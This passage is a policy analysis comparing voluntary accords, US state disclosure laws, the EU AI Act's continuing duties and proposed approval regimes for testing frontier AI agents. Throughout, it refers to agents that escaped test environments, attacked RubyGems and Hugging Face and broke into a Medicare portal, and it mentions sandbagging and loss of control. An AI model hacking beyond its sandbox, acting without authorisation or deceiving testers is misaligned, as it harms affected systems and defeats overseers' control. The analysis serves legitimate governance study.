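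This complicates the case for voluntary testing. If companies cooperate because they fear what the government will do to them, the system has much of the force of regulation without the published criteria and right of appeal that a statute could provide. The think tank wants Congress to create both.

The UK also relies on agreements. Microsoft signed one with the AI Security Institute (AISI) on the same day as its American one, and Superintelligence describes the British agreement as deliberately broader. AISI's evaluations of Mythos Preview and Astra show that this kind of testing can produce unflattering results. If a developer refuses early access, AISI can test the model only once it is on sale, too late for the results to affect the release.

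The UK government's position on binding rules in late 2026 is less clear. The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that breaches of the country's cyber defences were likely and wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. He may have meant a law, but he could equally have meant better security or firmer agreements with the companies.

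### Can anyone enforce the promises?

The obvious objection to the accord is that nobody can enforce it. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise to the president without breaking any law.

Supporters reply that breaking such a promise would hurt these companies, which need customers and investors to trust them. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A lot of money is also at stake. Altman said in the same week that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The December dates strengthen this pressure because journalists can now ask six companies who their auditor is.

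Bad conduct only hurts a company's reputation if people find out about it, though. OpenAI's reputation didn't suffer from the RubyGems attack during the four months when nobody outside the company could connect OpenAI to the packages. An audit that goes only to the board doesn't solve this problem, because a company can keep its good reputation despite a terrible report.

Another reply is that the promises may become law. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine reports that Washington is considering giving it legal force. The people involved seem to disagree about how likely this is. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October. In *White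 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes the accord to mean that the US will stick with self-regulation, and as of early December that looks like the better reading.

Existing law might allow some enforcement in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a firm that publicly promised an independent audit and never got one. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. He is also a vice-chair of the task force that is supposed to work with the companies, so it is difficult to predict how hard he would press them.

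The industry may also try to regulate itself more formally. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies are already planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Such a body could define what counts as an independent auditor much faster than Congress could. American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organisation, but most have to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. A purely private body would have no power over a developer that stayed out, as Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord.

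## The case for disclosure laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they test their models and what they found. The laws don't specify which tests to run, but the state can fine a developer for misleading the public or for breaking its own published policy. California's law took effect in January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, except for parts of the Illinois law, which take effect a year later.

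### Why supporters would rather not fix a test

Nobody yet knows how to test agents well, so a legislature that chose a test now could easily choose a bad one. Even a good test written into a statute might not remain useful for long, because developers could train their models to pass it.

A disclosure law works even when there is no agreed test. Companies publish what they do, researchers compare the methods, and a later legislature can make the better ones compulsory. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature wrote of "a robust and transparent evidence environment". It also noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough.

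Supporters can also argue that disclosure suits an early stage of the science. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Publishing a document is fairly cheap, so a state can require it early and lose little if its view of the science is wrong.

But the laws are also the product of bargaining. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Another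 analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Testing is immature, which is a good reason not to prescribe a benchmark, but it doesn't explain why the audits were removed, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described even if no one has settled which tests are best.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the act's duties, and all of its civil penalties, apply only to "large frontier developers", whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

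SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The agents that attacked RubyGems had little or no human oversight, but the known harm was far below $1 billion, and SB 53 does not require companies to publish how they prevent break-ins of that size.

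A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

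The release report is due by the day a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The act doesn't require outside evaluation of each model, so a large developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

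**Internal use.** SB 53 requires a release report only when a company makes a model available to third parties, and access for evaluators doesn't count. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries may help officials, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, so they don't give outside researchers any evidence to compare.

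SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. These protections are important in a disclosure law because staff are among the few people who can tell that a published account is false.

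**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A company can incur the penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a materially misleading statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. The sum is modest, but the act makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own promises, which the White House accord did not.

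### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to another firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

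The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one very close to California's, including the same thresholds and release report. The framework must describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, which is slightly stricter than California's wording. The bill has no whistleblower section and does not require an outside audit.

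A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Large developers pay for the office and must file a disclosure statement with it every two years. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so audits were evidently less controversial there than they had been in California.

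The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Illinois has whistleblower rules like California's and the same maximum fines as New York.

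### One release in three states

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release an agent in all three states on 1 March 2027, and the agent runs on a new model above the computing threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework on the company's website | Yes | Yes, in detail | From 1 January 2028 |
| Report by the day of release, with summaries of risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
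| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | In the release report | In the release report | In the release report |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services | To the new office in the Department of Financial Services | To the state emergency management agency |
| Disclosure statement naming the company, its owners and contacts | No | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Every year, plus a fee |
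| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The company can meet much of this with one document, because all three states accept a release report included in a system card, the technical report many developers already publish with a new model.

The developer can also choose its own tests. It could run the agent through a simulated network ten times with the safety filters off, or once with the filters on, and either would comply if its framework allowed it. None of the three laws specifies a benchmark, a minimum number of attempts or a type of test environment. They also don't let an official stop a release because of a bad result. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the listed contents of that statement are unrelated to testing.

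The reporting requirement may also miss some new agents, because a report is due only for a new or substantially modified model. If the developer gave last year's model a browser and an email account, it would have a new agent but arguably not a new model, so it might not owe a new report. In its own framework, the developer explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

### Federal attempts to override the states

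On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. He wanted to avoid 50 conflicting sets of rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one takes an act of Congress or a successful court case.

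In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

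The escapes made Congress more interested in safety but didn't produce a law before the elections. In September, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November concerned electricity costs.

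The Democrats' victory in November changed who would write a federal law, but Trump can still veto it. Many in the new Congress want strict regulation, while Trump prefers a light touch, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. The three state laws still stood in early December.

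It is debatable whether the three state laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues use that word, but DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that all three follow the same template. Supporters of the laws want a national standard led by the states, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A company can write one framework for all three, so the complaint about conflicting rules is weak so far. It would become stronger if more states added their own audits and registration systems.

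The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept such a standard in place of its whole act, but only if the standard also required equivalent audits.

### Accurate reports of weak tests

The main weakness of disclosure laws is that a company can comply with them while testing poorly, as long as it discloses what it did. If a developer had committed in its framework to only one attempt at the UK institute's simulated network attack, Claude Mythos Preview would probably have failed, and the developer could have truthfully reported that the model did not complete the attack. The penalties also favour modest promises, because a company that promises ten runs and carries out eight breaks the law, while one that promises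 a single run and completes it does not.

False reports are also a problem. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. From 2028, the Illinois audits should make lying harder, but they won't do much about weak tests that a company reports honestly, because the auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

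Supporters can reply that a weak test does less damage when everyone can see that it is weak. If a company discloses that it tried an attack once, with the filters on, researchers, customers and legislators know how little the result shows. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so as testing institutes publish good methods, companies will find it more embarrassing to ignore them. Legislators can then tighten the law, as Illinois did when it added audits nine months after Newsom signed SB 53.

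This is a good reply if the reports are detailed, but the laws only require summaries. A company could write that its model stayed below the cyber threshold and leave out the number of attempts and the state of the filters, which a reader would need to know. A state could require companies to publish those conditions without prescribing any tests. New York's office may already be able to require this through its rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

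SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that the law did not cover the attack, an omission Wiener considers a mistake. California sued OpenAI anyway in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a much older legal idea that does not depend on a disclosure law.

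## The case for a continuing duty enforced by a regulator

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risk from the start of training until they retire the model, so truthfully reporting a weak test isn't enough to comply. Developers can choose their own methods, within a code of practice, but they answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect the models and fine the developers.

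The main argument for a continuing duty is that a model's risks change. Further training can make it more capable, a new tool can give it more ways to act, and users may find a way around its safeguards months after launch. A test just before release can miss risks that emerge later, and it comes too late for those that arise during training, when OpenAI's agents, for example, were already trying to get online.

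Supporters also want a regulator that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The European Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access and fine companies that refuse.

### Which models count, and what their developers owe

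These duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk means a danger, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products that use them. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of the company's revenue.

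The European Commission explains in its guidance that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can accept or reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

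The threshold is becoming outdated. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the experts who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. If it doesn't, the AI Office may have to divide its attention among many models that are far from the frontier.

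The institute also hosts the text of *Article 55*, which requires the developers of these models to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
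- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The phrase "state of the art" lets the standard rise without a change in the law, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may no longer comply in 2027. But a company can't be certain in advance that its tests are good enough, a problem the code is meant to address.

### When tests are due

A company that signs the code agrees to run light tests throughout a model's life, at points it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It might test after each stage of training or before it gives more people access. These tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the code's full standards. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

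The company must complete the full assessment at least before release. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.

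The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. The code requires measurable risk levels for the four dangers and a safety margin for errors, such as a test that understates what the model can do, but it doesn't fix the level at which a company must stop. OpenAI could probably also have released Astra under the code, but it would have had to give the AI Office a detailed justification and specify the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

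Suppose the company that plans to release an agent in three American states on 1 March 2027 has also signed the code and launches in the EU that day. It must send the AI Office a report on the model by then. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report by that date and the full one up to 15 business days later, on 22 March. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for going ahead, but the office may not receive the full test results until three weeks after the launch, so the code isn't a system of advance approval.

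The company must then update its report at least every six months for as long as the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip an update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. It must also reassess the model whenever something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include new tools, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model.

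This largely closes the gap that the state laws leave when a company adds new tools to an old model. Under the code, the company would probably have to finish a new assessment before it released the change.

### How hard testers must try

A poor score can mean that a model is weak or that its testers didn't try very hard. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out what a model can really do. They might give the model more time to reason, write better instructions, improve the software around it or train it further on the task.

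The code requires state-of-the-art elicitation in a full assessment. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who might plausibly misuse the model, and they must test it with the kinds of tools and software customers are likely to use, so a set of written questions is not enough to test an agent. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging).

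The evaluation team should get access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The team also needs enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Under California's law, a company can truthfully report a single attempt at a simulated attack, but that would hardly meet the European standard. The code lists large samples and repeated runs under different conditions among the signs of a sound method. The company must also send the AI Office all the relevant results, explain how it elicited them, and provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can read these samples to see whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because its software crashed.

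Better elicitation also makes testing more dangerous, as OpenAI found in July. The code requires security around unreleased models, including isolated environments, but the stated purpose of this requirement is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. As far as is known, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage without copying their own model out.

### When a company needs an outside evaluator

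With two exceptions, the code requires a company to use independent outside evaluators in addition to its own testers. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. The exception makes sense for a small or cheap model that is clearly weaker than an older one. A new flagship would rarely qualify, because companies build flagships to score higher.

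A company can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searched for a qualified one and found none. It must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This is the weaker exception. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as very thin, so a company might honestly fail to find anyone. But a company that would rather not be tested could also make an unattractive offer and report that nobody accepted it. It would have to justify itself to the AI Office in its report, so how strictly the exception applies depends on the officials who review the justification.

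Outside testing continues after release. Unless the similarly-safe exception applies, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This matters because the public otherwise sees little. The company must give the AI Office a nearly unredacted report but has to publish only a summary, and only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The regulator gets a much better report under the code than under California's law, although California's law gives outsiders a firmer right to a published one.

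### What signing changes

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed the code but accepted the White House accord, which Amazon and Microsoft did not accept.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies either way, so Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI. A signatory can point to the code to prove that it fulfils them. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission some other adequate method, perhaps by explaining how its practices differ from the code's, and should expect more questions (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a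 fine, which may reduce the amount.

A signature doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies. Only a formal European standard could do that, and until one exists the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the act. In the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

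### What the Commission can now do

In the Commission's online edition of the act, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out the Commission's powers over these companies, and *Article 101* sets out the fines. The emergency power in the table comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
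|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a company complies, or when its scientific panel gives good reasons for a request |
| Evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require new safeguards | When an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate |
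| Make a company's promises binding | When the company offers safeguards against a systemic risk during formal talks |
| Order emergency measures, including keeping a model off the market | When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the act |
| Fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a company intentionally or negligently breaks the act, or fails to provide information, give access or carry out a required measure |

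The power to evaluate lets the Commission test far more than an ordinary customer could. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access the company's own staff have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, which should help keep the tests secret so that companies can't train their models to pass them.

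The fines are much larger than the American ones. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be $60 million for a company with revenue of $2 billion, or 60 times California's maximum for one violation. Christoph puts the figure for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with two other articles of the act but, oddly, doesn't mention Article 55. To get a company to test its models better, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate a model first, obtain promises from the company or threaten a fine. The emergency power could also end up in court, because Articles 91 to 93 contain nothing like it and a company whose launch was blocked would have good reason to object.

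Before the Commission adopted these procedures, CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), from an association of technology companies, asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection for the models and more legal certainty. The concern about security is reasonable, since a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and every inspector with access is another possible source of a leak. The final rules require the Commission to check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them. They also give a company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

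Politics may restrain the Commission more than procedure does. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Withdrawing an American company's best model from the European market would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

### The first requests for information

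In late August the Commission sent companies its first formal requests for information, which Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes as its first regulatory move under the act. The safety requests covered how companies protect their models from security threats, allow independent external testing and monitor models after release, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

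It isn't entirely clear how many companies had to answer these questions. Borak reports that requests on safety and transparency went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital, which advises companies on AI rules, says the requests sent to more than 30 companies were about copyright and were separate from the safety requests. That seems more likely, because the code's drafters expected the safety duties to apply to at most 15 companies.

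The topics were well chosen, because external testing is the part of the code with the easiest exceptions and the answers should show how often companies use them. But the companies are still describing their own conduct. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the Commission's requests for missing training-data summaries "a necessary first step" and added that information requests alone won't enforce the act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

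As a precedent for a slow start to enforcing the AI Act, Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw that the Commission was prepared to investigate.

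### Withdrawing one model and carrying on with another

In September, when journalists asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, agrees that the legal powers exist but says the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise to use them.

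The reporting duty already applied in May, when OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, but the power to fine did not apply until August. Soares reports that OpenAI never submitted the report that the act required. The duty achieved little in that case without enforcement, which is a reason to expect more from the new powers, but also to doubt the law until the Commission uses them.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regards market restrictions as one of the act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that companies can reply that "they have shut down a model and are using a different one". OpenAI has already done something similar without being ordered to. It deactivated the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and about seven weeks after the attack it launched Astra, which did worse than earlier models in the UK institute's simulations. Recalling the prototype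 would have changed nothing, even if the Commission's powers reach models that are still in testing, which lawyers dispute.

The rules make this kind of substitution harder in some cases. The Commission treats everything a developer later builds from the same large training run as the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), so a company can't pass off a slightly retrained model as new by renaming it. A model from a separate run does count as new, but its developer has duties for it under Article 55 if it poses systemic risk. Withdrawing a model doesn't rule out a fine either, because the Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose one.

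Pandit's objection still has force, because much of what went wrong in July had little to do with one particular model. A replacement would have gone into the same poorly sealed test environment, under the same staff who had let the run continue in June. Orders about how a company tests would therefore do more good than orders about which model it sells. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. The Commission could also make some of OpenAI's own reforms binding, such as its rule on pausing runs after severe alerts, which the company adopted voluntarily and can relax on its own. If OpenAI had offered the rule as a binding commitment, the Commission could reopen the case when the company broke it, whichever model it was running by then.

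## The case for independent evaluation or approval before release

Under the EU's code, outside evaluators help test most new flagship models, but the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some legislators want someone else to have a say in that decision. A company that has spent heavily on an agent has an incentive to find it fit for release, especially if a rival is about to launch. This matters even if the company is honest, because many test results are ambiguous and easy to interpret in one's own favour.

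The UK already has respected outside testers, but they have no legal powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the AI Security Institute's work invaluable, but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. On 18 November, the committee recommended that the government close ten gaps in the UK's safety framework, including the lack of legal powers to access models, demand safety evidence before release and halt deployment.

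### Evaluation, veto and licence

Suppose outside testers find that a new agent can take over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer believes its filters will stop customers from using the agent this way, but the testers are less sure.

If the law only requires an outside evaluation, the company can read the report and launch anyway, though the findings might embarrass it.

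If a regulator can block releases, an agent goes on sale unless officials step in. To do that, they have to notice a problem, gather evidence and be ready to defend their order in court. The European Commission's emergency power works roughly like this.

Under a licensing system, a company cannot legally release an agent until an authority approves it. The company has to persuade the officials, and if they are undecided or slow, the agent stays off the market.

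A veto and a licence can both stop a dangerous agent. When an agent's safety is uncertain, a licensing system holds back its release until the regulator approves it, whereas a veto system allows release unless the regulator objects. Such uncertainty will be common, because a more skilful tester can often find capabilities in the same model that others missed. Supporters of licensing think the company should bear the burden of this uncertainty. Opponents reply that nobody can prove an agent safe, so a cautious official could always find a reason to delay approval.

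### Australia's proposed safety rules

Australia has proposed a compulsory evaluation. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for safety and security standards and a regulator to enforce them, in response to the Medicare break-in. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to:

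- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain security controls during development as well as deployment;
- carry out risk assessments;
- add cybersecurity safeguards;
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks;
- report incidents to the government quickly.

The rules would apply to all frontier AI companies "operating in Australia", and a bill will have to define both "frontier" and "operating". The definition of "operating" may matter more. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one, so a rule limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it, while a rule for companies that do business there could have applied to OpenAI.

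The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that broke the rules, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention a power to stop a release. If the plan includes no such power, a company would have to let outsiders test its agent but could still release it after a bad result. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the break-in, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

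No bill has yet made these proposals law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date for reporting. In July, Albanese promised broader national AI standards, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported at the time that the legislation should reach parliament in early 2027, so developers will probably not face the new duties until well into that year at the earliest.

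The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, makes the economic argument for the plan, which is that the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. But the review also calls for close cooperation with developers, because they know the most about their models, and suggests exchanging staff with them. A government that relies on companies for its expertise may find it awkward to punish them.

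An Australian parliamentary committee proposed stronger measures in October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. This concession is useful but fairly small, since reporting an incident doesn't let an outsider delay a product.

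### What the American bills would do

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems. That September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published an outline for a law that included licensing by an independent body. The bill they introduced two years later is more modest, although people often describe it as a licensing bill.

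The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's. Developers would have to take part and hand over any material the programme needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. A company that didn't comply could not release its system and would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

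The bill covered in Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) would allow a company to release a model once it had taken part in the evaluation program and supplied the required materials. The article says the model would also have to meet safety criteria, but the bill sets none, so a company could receive an alarming report and launch the next day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) more accurately calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would probably develop into active regulation. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements.

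This sequence makes sense because Congress would see test results before deciding whether to license anything. The definitions are less careful. The programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any "loss-of-control scenario". That term would cover the Hugging Face attack, but also any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A coding agent that edited the wrong file would arguably count, so the statistics could mix trivial mistakes with break-ins.

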